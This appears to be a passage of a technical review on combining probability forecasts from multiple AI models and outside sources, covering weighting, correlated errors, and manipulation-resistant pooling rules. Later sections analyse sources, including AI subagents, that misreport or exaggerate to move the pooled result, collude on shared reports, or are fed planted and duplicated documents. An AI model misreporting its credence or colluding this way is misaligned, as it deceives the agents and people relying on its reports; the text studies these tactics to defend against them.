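| Rule | Pairs that matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs that did at least as well as both members | Groups with at least one pair that matched or beat the strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear pooling | 28.1% | 95.7% | 11 of 16 |
| Fitted log-odds pooling | 7.5% | 91.2% | 8 of 16 |
| Simple mean | 6.2% | 65.7% | 8 of 16 |
| Equal-weight log-odds mean | 4.6% | 61.5% | 8 of 16 |

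Fitting clearly helped. It improved the Brier score for 85% of pairs under linear pooling and 77% under log-odds pooling. The gap between the two fitted rules is harder to interpret, because "linear" here doesn't mean a weighted average. The rule is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, capped at 1

and the coefficients need not sum to one. Among the best pairs in each group, the sums ran from about 0.66 to 1.06. In one group, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a coefficient of 0.53 and GPT-4o with 0.13, so two reports of 0.60 became 0.40. That corrects models that forecast "yes" too often. The fitted log-odds rule had no constant and no negative coefficients, so it could never move two reports of 0.60 below one half. Its lower success rate may therefore reflect the missing constant rather than any weakness in averaging log-odds. Without fitting, the two kinds of averaging were only 1.6 points apart.

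As a check, Peng and colleagues recalibrated each weaker model on its own, with a slope and a constant. The best recalibrated model matched the strongest forecaster in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only 2. This suggests that pairing helps beyond rescaling, although the comparison favours the pairs because the best of each kind was chosen using the test scores, from 1,121 pairs but only 190 single candidates.

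Because of that use of the test data, the figure of 11 groups out of 16 shows that a good pair existed, not that a developer could have identified it beforehand. The 28.1% doesn't depend on choosing the best pairs. It may even be slightly low, because choosing the strongest model by its test score favours models that were lucky on the test. The random split also separated subquestions of the same question, so the test questions weren't entirely new. For example, "Will it rain in both cities?" could be in the training half and "Will it rain in City A but not in City B?" in the test half.

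Larger pools brought little further gain. Fitted linear pools matched the strongest model in 11 groups with two members, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

### Fifteen models and 160 questions

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested weights on questions that came later than the ones used to fit them. Fifteen models, from Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6, gave probabilities for questions from the prediction market Manifold without searching for news. Douven fitted the weights on 160 questions that resolved before September 2025 and tested them on 94 that resolved afterward. The halved Brier scores were:

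| Method | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Simple mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |
| Always forecasting 50% | 0.250 |

Logistic regression improved on the simple mean by 23%, but always answering 50%, without using any of the fifteen models, would have achieved most of that improvement. A two-model formula that Douven extracted from a similar neural network has the same limitation. It applies the logistic function to Gemini Pro's probability minus Claude Haiku's, and it scored 0.243. The difference between two probabilities always lies between -1 and 1, so the formula can only return values between 0.27 and 0.73, and much of its success comes from avoiding extreme probabilities.

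Nine of the fifteen fitted weights were negative. Douven found that the size of a model's weight was related to how independent its errors were (a rank correlation of 0.48) but hardly to its accuracy (−0.08). He concluded that the regression exploits differences in the models' errors. The negative weights fit the two-source formula, in which a strongly correlated source can get a negative coefficient. But a regression with about eleven questions per weight would also produce scattered negative values by chance. The regression beat the simple mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a minority of them.

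The experiment also showed that some models had seen the answers to older questions in training. Accuracy was 5 to 26 percentage points higher on questions that resolved before a model's training data ended. On the original set of 208 questions, the average of the five small local models had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than the average of the ten cloud-hosted models. On the 94 questions free of this contamination, the gap was 9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. Weights fitted to the older questions would partly reward models for remembering answers, which doesn't help an agent make predictions about a delivery that hasn't arrived yet.

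### How often models make the same mistake

Weighting has limited effect when all the sources are wrong at once. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured shared errors among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

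On the main dataset, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers. The sample was chosen to include many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

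Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models that share a developer or base architecture, but also between models that are individually accurate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 open models that judged the same claims. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims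 that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. (These figures come from a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity. With another type of classifier, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.)

The arithmetic explains why. If two models accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

share that both accept = e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1−e₁)e₂(1−e₂)]

If two sources each have a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of questions. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. An agent that replaces an accurate model with a less accurate one from another family can easily end up worse off, even if their errors are less correlated.

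A group of sources can also all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Suppose three sources are each wrong half the time and no two of them have correlated errors. They might never all be wrong at once, or they might all be wrong a quarter of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models studied, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen cases is a small number, and some could be mistakes in the answer key.

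Such measurements are harder to interpret for probabilities. Spiro reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among the three models in that study, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Because two forecasters' errors include the same outcome, they can be correlated even when the forecasters' evidence is independent. For example, if two calibrated sources with independent evidence each report 0.80 or 0.20 for events that happen half the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.64. So 0.77 doesn't mean that the models share three quarters of their evidence. Instead of putting that figure into the equal-correlation formula, an agent should calculate the correlation of the reported log-odds separately among late and punctual deliveries.

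### Choosing which models to ask

If the agent can query only a few sources per question, it also has to choose which ones. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* that when errors are independent, the best team of k models for yes/no answers is the k most accurate ones. This can fail when errors are correlated. On one medical question in the paper, a mixed team with an average accuracy of 72% reached the right answer, while a team of mostly GPT models, with an average of 81%, did not.

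They also calculate how much error remains however many models an agent adds. In their model, each answer depends partly on a difficulty that all models share and partly on separate luck. Luck averages out, but on a sufficiently hard question, most models will be wrong. If every model has accuracy α and the hidden scores that decide right or wrong have correlation ρ, the error rate can't fall below

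Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, the floor is 4.6% at a correlation of 0.25 and 11.7% at 0.5.

The proposed method builds the team one model at a time, always adding the one whose answers give the most information about the truth beyond what the current members provide. It beat choosing the most accurate models on two sets of exam questions and one set of film reviews. The agent needs many graded questions to estimate how each candidate's answers relate to those of the whole team.

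Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) studied the same choice for probabilities in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*. They had five models forecast 113 Metaculus questions and tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one model. They averaged the probabilities in each combination and used a rescaled log score, on which a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best combination had two forecasts from a fine-tuned open model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Replacing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, although it was third best alone. Replacing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar.

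Some of this may be luck, because Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it. They also give no confidence intervals. The limit of three forecasts per model excluded any team made up of a single model. They measured diversity by how much the forecasts differed, and a lot of random noise in a model's forecasts would also raise that measure, though Grok 4's value to the team suggests that more than noise was involved.

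A source with different information can be worth including even if it is less accurate. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, *AIA Forecaster* was slightly less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone. But averaging sources that share a bias leaves that bias in place and can make it worse. *Wisdom from Diversity* found this when it averaged several models' responses to headlines chosen to provoke biased answers. Weights that varied locally did better than a single overall average.

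### A supervising model instead of a formula

An agent could skip the formula and have a language model read all the reports and decide. *AIA Forecaster* first tried this by giving a model the individual forecasts with their reasoning and asking for a final probability. The model's answers were substantially less accurate than a plain average of the forecasts, and its reasoning showed that it gave too much weight to outliers.

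The developers then changed the supervisor's task so that it finds where the forecasters disagree and runs new searches to settle those points before giving a forecast. If one forecaster believes that a shipment has cleared customs and another doesn't, the supervisor can look up the shipment's status. The developers report that this works better than averaging. But the supervisor has evidence that the average lacks, so the result doesn't show which method is better at merging the same information.

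Chen's results support the same conclusion. A method that outputs one of its members' answers fails when all of them are wrong, so no vote or choice among the 67 models could exceed 94.8% accuracy on the mathematics problems. A supervisor that only picks an answer has the same limit and may fall well short of it. Chen showed GPT-5-mini each question with a summary of the strengths of 15 models and asked which one should answer. It chose the best overall model every time, so it did no better than that model alone. Perfect choices would have added 4.4 points.

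Newer models can merge reports well if they know exactly how the reports arose, as in Shao and colleagues' test. A supervisor can also use the reasoning behind the forecasts, which mattered most for Yuan and colleagues' trained reviser. It makes sense for the supervising model to find shared documents, misread questions and factual disputes, and for a program to do the arithmetic. The agent should also keep the plain average, so that it can check on past questions whether the supervisor does better.

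### Letting subagents confer first

Subagents could also discuss the question before they report. The evidence on whether this helps is indirect and mixed. Spiro cites research on people which found that seeing others' predictions reduced the diversity of opinion and could make the combined forecast less accurate. Peng and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on debate between language models as one example of several model outputs together outperforming a stronger model. Turkmen and colleagues cite a study that found diminishing or negative returns from coordination once a single agent was right more than about 45% of the time. This evidence doesn't settle how discussion affects the probabilities that an agent will pool afterward.

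When subagents share evidence, the correct pooling rule changes. Suppose two subagents start from a prior of one half and have independent evidence, and each would privately report 0.80. If they exchange their documents and reason well, both will correctly move to 0.94, and the agent should use that number unchanged. If the agent still multiplies the odds, it gets 0.996, because each report now contains all the evidence.

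Discussion can also spread a mistake. If two subagents would have privately reported 0.30 and 0.80, multiplicative pooling of those reports gives 0.63. If the second persuades the first to report 0.80 without offering new evidence, the same rule gives 0.94, and the agent loses the warning that their disagreement would have provided.

It is therefore safer to record each subagent's private credence before any discussion. The subagents can then exchange documents and specific objections rather than probabilities. The agent can treat their answers after the discussion as a single new report, but weights fitted to private reports don't apply to it. Once enough questions have been resolved, the agent can score both the pooled private credences and the pooled credences from after discussion, and keep whichever does better.

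### Little, moderate and ample data

How much fitting to do depends on the number of past questions per coefficient. Peng and colleagues had about 500 to 1,500 subquestions for two coefficients, and fitting usually helped. Douven had 160 questions for fifteen coefficients, and the result barely beat a constant forecast of 50%. The boundaries below are rough.

With fewer than about 50 resolved questions, the agent should use equal weights and count near-identical models as one source. It should assume that the sources' errors are highly correlated, and so extremize little or not at all. It can still look for shared errors without knowing any outcomes. Gorbett and colleagues do this by asking two models separately about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. This check misses cases in which both models confidently accept the false statement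 and reject the true one, so passing it is only weak evidence that the models don't share errors.

With a few hundred questions, the agent can fit a slope and a constant for each source, then a single extremizing factor for the pool. If it also wants unequal weights, it should move the fitted weights partway toward equality. For example, moving halfway changes weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3. The agent can choose how far to move them by testing several values on questions it didn't use for fitting.

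With several hundred questions per source, separate coefficients become worthwhile. The agent should fit them on older questions and test them on newer ones, keep related subquestions on the same side of the split, and exclude questions that resolved before any model's training data ended. It should include a constant, and compare the result with equal weights and with the best single source. Small differences may be due to chance. In one of Peng and colleagues' groups, the strongest model's Brier score had a margin of error of ±0.012 on 533 test subquestions. With 100 questions, it would be about ±0.028. When a developer replaces a subagent's model, the agent should return to equal weights until it has new data, because the old weights were fitted to the previous model.

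Several signs suggest that an agent has fitted too much:

- The fitted pool beats equal weights on the questions used for fitting but not on later ones.
- A coefficient changes sign, or changes greatly in size, when the agent leaves out a tenth of the questions and fits again.
- Two similar models get large coefficients with opposite signs.
- Most of the improvement comes from a handful of questions.

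A negative coefficient that passes these checks may be real. If it doesn't pass, the agent should set it to zero and refit the others.

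## Sources that misreport to move the result

Weights fitted to past reports are useful only if the sources keep reporting in the same way, and a source that cares what the agent concludes may change how it reports. Suppose the purchasing agent buys its two forecasts from outside companies. A weather service has a credence of 0.30 in a late delivery, and a port-monitoring service has a credence of 0.80. If both report honestly, equal-weight linear pooling gives 0.55. If the weather service reports 0.10 instead, the result falls to 0.45, which is closer to its actual credence of 0.30.

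*The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) roughly defines a source as able to manipulate the pooled probability of a claim if the result of honest reporting differs from the source's own credence and a false report would move the result toward that credence. The definition concerns only the opportunity to manipulate, whether or not the source would want to use it.

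### Why almost every rule can be manipulated

Dietrich and List prove that if the agent needs probabilities for more than one claim and its negation, no pooling rule meets all three of these conditions:

- No source can ever manipulate the pooled probability of any claim.
- If all sources hold the same opinion, the pool returns it.
- No single source always determines the result.

Any two of the conditions can hold together. A rule that copies one source meets the first two, a rule that ignores the reports and returns a fixed answer meets the first and third, and linear pooling meets the last two.

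The proof shows that an immune rule would have to be linear, and that linear pooling isn't immune:

1. Suppose a source changes its report but keeps the same probability for a late delivery. If the pooled probability of lateness was below the source's credence, the change can't raise it, because that would be manipulation. The pooled probability is then still below the source's credence, so changing the report back can't raise it either. It therefore hasn't moved. The same argument works in reverse if the pooled probability was above the source's credence.
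2. If the pooled probability equalled the source's credence and then moved, a source that sincerely held the second opinion could have reported the first and obtained exactly its own credence. So the pooled probability can't move in this case either. Changing the reports one source at a time shows that the rule satisfies eventwise independence.
3. Eventwise independence and the second condition together leave only linear pooling, by the theorem from the section on averaging probabilities.
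4. Now suppose a source changes its report to match the pooled probability. The result must stay the same. Otherwise, a source that sincerely held that credence could switch to the original report and get exactly what it wanted.
5. Linear pooling fails this test unless one source has all the weight. If the weather service raises its report from 0.30 to 0.55, the pool moves from 0.55 to 0.675.

Sources can manipulate multiplicative pooling even though it doesn't preserve agreement. Raising any source's report always raises the result, so a source that thinks the result is too low can push it up by exaggerating its report.

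Geometric pooling has the same weakness. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (Feys, 2026) studies formulas that set prices on cryptocurrency exchanges and applies the results to opinion pooling. Under geometric pooling, any source with a weight between 0 and 1 can move the result exactly to its own credence if it knows the other reports. The weather service can get 0.30 by reporting 0.044. With a weight of only 0.1, it could still get 0.30 by reporting less than one in a billion. Linear pooling limits how far a source can move the result. With equal weights, the weather service can't bring it below 0.40, even by reporting 0.

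### When every source exaggerates

If one source can gain by exaggerating, so can the others. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, work out where this leads when the sources want the same outcome and disagree only about probabilities. In their example, a group divides one unit of wealth between two possible outcomes and keeps only the part placed on the outcome that happens. Its utility is the logarithm of what it keeps. The best division matches the pooled credence, so a source with credence p expects the group to get

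p × ln(pool) + (1−p) × ln(1−pool)

This is highest when the pool equals p. Under equal-weight linear pooling, a source that expects the other to report r should therefore report 2p − r, or the nearer of 0 and 1 if 2p − r falls outside that range.

If the port service reports 0.80, the weather service's best report is 0.60 − 0.80, which is negative, so it reports 0. The port service's best response is then 1.60, which is above the maximum, so it reports 1. Neither can then gain by changing its report, and the result is 0.50. Credences of 0.01 and 0.51 would produce the same reports and the same result. If both credences are on the same side of one half, the result is the credence closer to one half. For example, sources with credences of 0.10 and 0.30 report 0 and 0.60, and the result is 0.30.

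For n sources and a yes/no question, Chambers and colleagues prove that the result is

median(p₁, …, pₙ, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n−1)/n)

For three sources with credences of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.80, the fixed values are 1/3 and 2/3, and the median of all five numbers is 1/3. Two sources report 0 and the third reports 1, so the average is just the share of sources that report 1.

With three options, exaggeration can leave every source worse off. Suppose one source assigns probability 1/2 each to a customs hold and an on-time delivery, and another assigns 1/2 each to a depot closure and an on-time delivery. Averaging their honest reports gives 1/2 for an on-time delivery and 1/4 for each cause of delay. When the sources report strategically, each reports 2/3 instead of 1/2 for the delay that only it considers possible, and the average becomes 1/3 for all three options. Both sources would have preferred the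 honest result, and the average no longer reflects their agreement that the chance of an on-time delivery was 1/2.

The game assumes that the sources know one another's credences and don't learn from them. An agent can make exaggeration riskier by keeping each report secret until all have arrived. But a source can still guess that the others are too low without knowing their exact numbers, and raise its own report.

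### How far one false report can move each rule

Often only one source has a reason to misreport. Suppose five equally weighted sources judge a claim and four report honestly. The table shows the pooled result when the fifth gives an extreme report, with and without a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.99 on all reports.

| Rule | Four reports of 0.9, one of 0.0001 | Same, with limits | Four reports of 0.001, one of 0.9999 | Same, with limits |
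|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Geometric | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Multiplicative | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Linear pooling protects poorly against sources that exaggerate rare risks. A source with a weight of 0.2 can move the pool by at most 0.2, which is a modest change to a probability of 0.9 but can raise a risk of 0.001 about 200-fold. If a factory shuts down whenever the pooled risk of a chemical tank leak passes 0.05, one false report is enough to stop production. With equal weights, the agent would need at least 21 sources to prevent this.

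Geometric and multiplicative pooling are vulnerable to vetoes. Four reports of 0.9 have log-odds of 2.2 each, or 8.8 in total, so a single report of 0.0001, with log-odds of −9.2, outweighs them all. Honest reports of 0.001 hold up much better against a single report of 0.9999, because each has log-odds of −6.9. The pool still isn't safe, because the false source can report a probability even closer to 1. A report of 0.999998 would be enough to bring the geometric pool close to the shutdown threshold.

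Limiting reports helps against the veto, raising the geometric pool from 0.48 to 0.70. But it does harm in the rare-risk case, because it weakens the four honest reports as well as the false one. The geometric pool rises from 0.02 to 0.06, so the factory now shuts down. Even if all five sources honestly report 0.001, the limit raises the linear, geometric and median results to 0.01.

An alternative is to limit how far each report can be from the median. With a limit of 2 in log-odds, the geometric pool is 0.86 in the first case and 0.0015 in the second. On a yes/no question, this limit also keeps the pool externally Bayesian, because shared evidence shifts every report and the median by the same amount. However, a source with strong private evidence loses most of its influence when it has something important to report.

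### Medians

On a single yes/no question, a source can't bring the median closer to its own credence by misreporting. If its credence is above the median, raising its report has no effect, and lowering its report can only lower the median or leave it unchanged. Dietrich and List (2026) add in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the median needs only an ordering of the possible values. With an odd number of sources, the agent therefore gets the same result whether it uses probabilities or log-odds.

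With an even number of sources, there is no single middle report. Averaging the middle two lets sources move the result by misreporting again, and with two sources it is the same as linear pooling. The economist Hervé Moulin found the general solution in 1980: add fixed values to the list before taking the median. Two sources need one fixed value, and a base rate is a natural choice. If the sources report 0.30 and 0.80 and the base rate is 0.20, the median of the three values is 0.30. The result moves away from the base rate only as far as both sources support.

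This caution makes the median a poor way to use private evidence. Suppose four subagents know only the base rate and report 0.20, while a fifth has found a message from the driver saying the truck has broken down and reports 0.99. The median is still 0.20. Like linear and geometric pooling, the median also never goes beyond the individual reports, even when independent sources corroborate each other.

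Other positions in the ordering are just as hard to manipulate. An agent could use the second-lowest of five reports if its sources tend to forecast "yes" too often, as the three models in Spiro's study did. Dietrich and List cite a result that a suitable position can offset this kind of bias.

Medians can become inconsistent when there are more than two options:

| | Customs hold | Depot closure | On time |
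|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second source | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Third source | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The medians add up to 0.8. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a customs hold a probability of 0.375, but it also lets sources manipulate the result again. If the first source claims to be certain of a customs hold, the medians become 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, and the rescaled probability of a customs hold rises to 0.5, which is the first source's actual credence.

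Linked quantities raise the same difficulty. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's figures are consistent, but the product of the first two medians is €2,756 billion, while the median total output is €2,900 billion. An agent that merges estimates of unit price, quantity and total cost can have the same problem, which it could avoid by pooling only the price and quantity and calculating the cost from them.

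The premise-based approach does the same for probabilities. The agent takes medians for basic events that it treats as independent and calculates the rest. Dietrich and List note that this protects only the basic events. Suppose three sources give the first of two consignments probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95 of being late, and the second 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. The medians are 0.9 and 0.5, so the probability that both are late is 0.45. The first source's own figure is 0.09. By falsely reporting 0 for the first consignment, it lowers that median to 0.5 and the joint probability to 0.25.

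### Outcomes that have an order

Many of an agent's questions have ordered answers, such as how many days late a delivery will be. *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) shows that medians can work for these questions if the agent applies them to cumulative probabilities. For each number of days, the agent takes the median of the sources' probabilities that the delay will be no longer than that. These medians never decrease as the number of days grows, so subtracting neighbouring values always gives a consistent set of probabilities.

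Suppose the three sets of numbers in the table above were instead probabilities for "on time", "one or two days late" and "later". The sources' probabilities for "on time" are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, with a median of 0.3. Their probabilities for "at most two days late" are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, with a median of 0.8. The pool is therefore 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

No source can manipulate the pooled probability that the delay will pass any particular threshold. That protects an agent that books a courier whenever a delay of more than two days is likely enough. A source can still manipulate the probability of a band between thresholds. The first source gives "one or two days late" a probability of 0.3, and it can bring the pooled probability down from 0.5 to 0.3 by misreporting its probabilities for the three bands as 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

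Laraki and Varloot regard a lack of diversity as the main drawback of this rule. If two sources are certain that the parts will be on time and a third is certain that they will be a day late, the pool is certain that they will be on time. Their second rule, the proportional-cumulative, gives "on time" 2/3 and "a day late" 1/3. It includes the fixed values 1/n, 2/n, …, (n−1)/n along with the sources' reports when it takes each median, so for a yes/no question it gives the same result as the exaggeration game. An agent that expects its sources to play that game can use the proportional-cumulative instead of averaging. The sources can then report honestly, so the agent also learns what they believe.

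The second rule has its own defect, because it can give zero probability to an outcome that every source considers possible. Suppose three sources give "on time" probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, and all give "one or two days late" 0.1. Both cumulative medians are then 1/3, so the pool gives "one or two days late" a probability of zero. That would be a bad prior for an agent that expects further evidence.

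### Exploiting the agent's model of its sources

In supra-Bayesian pooling, the agent judges a report by the source's track record, so simple exaggeration stops working once the agent has seen enough of it. But a source that knows the agent's model can still move the result by reporting whatever number has the highest likelihood ratio in the agent's logs, whether or not it has any evidence. If the agent has learned that a report of 0.95 from this source barely changes the odds but a report of 0.80 triples them, the source will report 0.80.

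A source can also build up a good record before it starts to misreport. Suppose the logs cover 100 late deliveries and 400 punctual ones, and a source reported 0.80 before 30 of the late ones and 40 of the punctual ones. The likelihood ratio of that report is 3. If the source then gives ten false alarms, the ratio falls only to about 2.5. Giving more weight to recent reports would make the agent react faster, but it would base its estimates on fewer cases. No log can protect an agent from a source that answers 99 minor questions honestly and lies on the hundredth because the stakes are high.

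The agent can include the possibility that a source is dishonest in its model. Suppose a report comes before 10% of late deliveries and 0.01% of punctual ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1,000. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the source is trying to mislead the agent, in which case it would send this report half the time whatever the truth. The report's probability becomes 0.104 before a late delivery and 0.0051 before a punctual one, and the ratio falls to about 20. If the agent's prior probability of a late delivery is 0.20, the report raises it to 0.84 instead of 0.996. The same 1% chance of dishonesty barely affects weaker evidence, lowering a ratio of 3 to 2.9. Unlike a fixed limit on reports, this adjustment depends on how likely each source is to be dishonest. But the agent has to estimate that probability, and it may have no past cases of dishonesty to learn from.

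### What a subagent could gain

Dietrich and List note that a source with an opportunity to manipulate the result also needs enough information about the other reports, the ability to work out an effective lie, and a motive. Capable language models can do the arithmetic, so for an AI agent the important conditions are information and motive.

The company that runs an outside service may have a motive to misreport. A courier firm's forecasting tool, for example, might overstate delays to sell more deliveries. The agent's own subagents have no such commercial interest, but their training or instructions can have the same effect. Training that rewards a subagent for the accuracy of its own forecast pushes it toward reporting its credence, while training that rewards it for the accuracy of the pooled forecast pushes it toward whatever number corrects the other reports, as in the exaggeration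 game. The pooled forecast may become more accurate, but the subagent's number is then no longer a credence, and it may mislead the agent once another source changes. Telling a subagent to make sure that the factory never runs out of parts could also lead it to overstate delays.

An agent gives sources another motive to misreport if it gives more weight to those that state more confidence. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) warn in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* that independent language-model services could exaggerate their confidence to gain influence or rewards.

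### Payments and wagers

If the outcome becomes known, the agent can pay each source according to its accuracy. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) gives the standard Brier version, in which a source that reports p receives 1 − 2(1−p)² if the event happens and 1 − 2p² if it doesn't. A source that shifts its report by d from its true credence lowers its expected payment by 2d².

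A Brier payment makes honesty the best policy only for a source that cares about nothing else. Suppose a source would gain an amount g if the pooled probability moved from 0 to 1, and proportionally less for smaller moves. If its weight in a linear pool is w and the agent multiplies the Brier payment by k, the source does best to shift its report by gw/(4k). When g is 10, w is 0.5 and k is 10, the shift is 0.125. Doubling the payment halves the shift but doesn't eliminate it. Payments are also impractical for catastrophes and events in the distant future, which is why Laraki and Varloot look for rules that work without them.

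Luo and colleagues use payments to set the weights as well. In their mechanism, called WALLA, each source submits a prediction and a wager, and the wagers become the weights in the pool. The source's payout is

wager × (own score − baseline − c × wager)

The baseline depends only on the other sources, and c is a constant that penalizes large wagers. A source's prediction affects only its own score, so reporting its credence maximizes its expected payout whatever the others do. Its best wager is its expected advantage over the baseline divided by 2c, or zero if it expects to do worse than the baseline. Under an older mechanism, a source's best wager would be either zero or the maximum allowed.

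Each source's wager depends on the advantage it expects, which may differ from its actual advantage. Suppose the weather and port services know each other's reports and stand by their own. With c = 1/2 and the paper's version of the Brier score, each expects to beat the other by (0.80 − 0.30)², so both wager 0.25. They then get equal weights, whichever service is better informed. The wagers become useful only when sources use past payouts to learn where they do well.

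In the experiments, small networks attached to language models learned to do this. When four copies of a medical model answered research questions and only one copy had the relevant abstract, plain averaging was right 72% of the time and WALLA 87%. A centrally trained method that could read every copy's internal activity reached 88%. But WALLA's calibration error was higher than plain averaging's (0.098 compared with 0.023). With four different models on general-knowledge questions, WALLA was right 86.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best single model (87.2%). Only the wagers were trained, and the predictions came from fixed models, so these results don't show how the mechanism would perform against dishonest sources.

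A source that cares about the result can still buy influence. Suppose the other sources all report 0.9 and have wagered 1 in total. A source that also believes 0.9 but reports 0.0001 and wagers 1 would pull the linear pool down to 0.45, at an expected cost of about 1.3 units. Whether this deters the source depends on how much it values the units.

The paper also lets the agent use the wagers as weights in a geometric pool. Such a pool does not satisfy marginalization, as the earlier example with two causes of delay showed, although the paper says it does. An agent that uses this version of the mechanism should therefore fix its list of options before it asks for wagers.

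### Collusion

Paying sources for accuracy gives them a reason to coordinate their reports. If the weather and port services report 0.30 and 0.80, their Brier payments total 0.94 if the delivery is late and 0.54 if it is on time. If both report 0.55, the totals are 1.19 and 0.79, so they gain 0.25 either way. Any shared report between 0.49 and 0.60 guarantees them a higher total. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* cites a proof that sources who disagree can gain this way under every scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty.

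The agent pays more for less information. Suppose two services with independent evidence have credences of 0.02 and 0.80. Multiplicative pooling gives 0.08 if they report honestly, but 0.33 if both report 0.41.

With two sources, the agent can pay each one its own score minus the other's. The payments add up to zero, so the two have nothing to gain by coordinating, and each still does best by reporting honestly. With three sources, two can collude at the expense of the third. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* shows that, for larger groups, more elaborate contracts can reward honesty and rule out guaranteed profits from collusion.

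Neither version of WALLA's baseline prevents collusion. The first averages the other sources' scores. If two sources report 0.30 and 0.80 with equal wagers, a third that knows nothing about the delivery can report 0.55, make a small wager and profit whatever happens. The second scores the other sources' average prediction, so a single source can no longer profit this way. But under either version, if three sources have equal wagers, two with credences of 0.30 and 0.80 can raise their joint payout by both reporting 0.55.

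Collecting reports separately, before the sources can communicate, makes collusion harder. This helps much less against two services run by the same company, because the company can choose a strategy for both long before the agent asks its question.

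## Planted documents, copied sources and rewritten option lists

A person can try to change an agent's credence without controlling any of its sources. They can publish documents for the agent's search to find, republish one document many times, or influence the list of outcomes the agent asks about. Rewarding honest reports doesn't prevent this, because every subagent may report honestly on what it has read.

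### One document in many copies

Suppose the purchasing agent finds several documents about a delivery and has a subagent state a credence in lateness from each one separately. Three documents give 0.2. A rumour about a port closure gives 0.9, and it appears on k websites. With equal weights, the results are:

| Copies of the rumour (k) | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
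| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.75 | above 0.999 | 0.90 |

Each copy of the planted 0.9 report multiplies the odds of the multiplicative pool by 9, so enough copies can bring it as close to 1 as the attacker likes. The linear and geometric pools can't rise above 0.9. The median resists a single false report, but it becomes 0.9 once the copies outnumber the other documents. If a backup courier is worthwhile when the pooled probability is above 0.60, the attacker needs three copies against multiplicative pooling, four against geometric pooling or the median, and five against linear pooling. A floor and ceiling on reports wouldn't help, because 0.9 isn't extreme.

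The agent can instead group the documents by origin and count each group as one report. Every rule then returns the figure in the first row, however many websites repeat the rumour.

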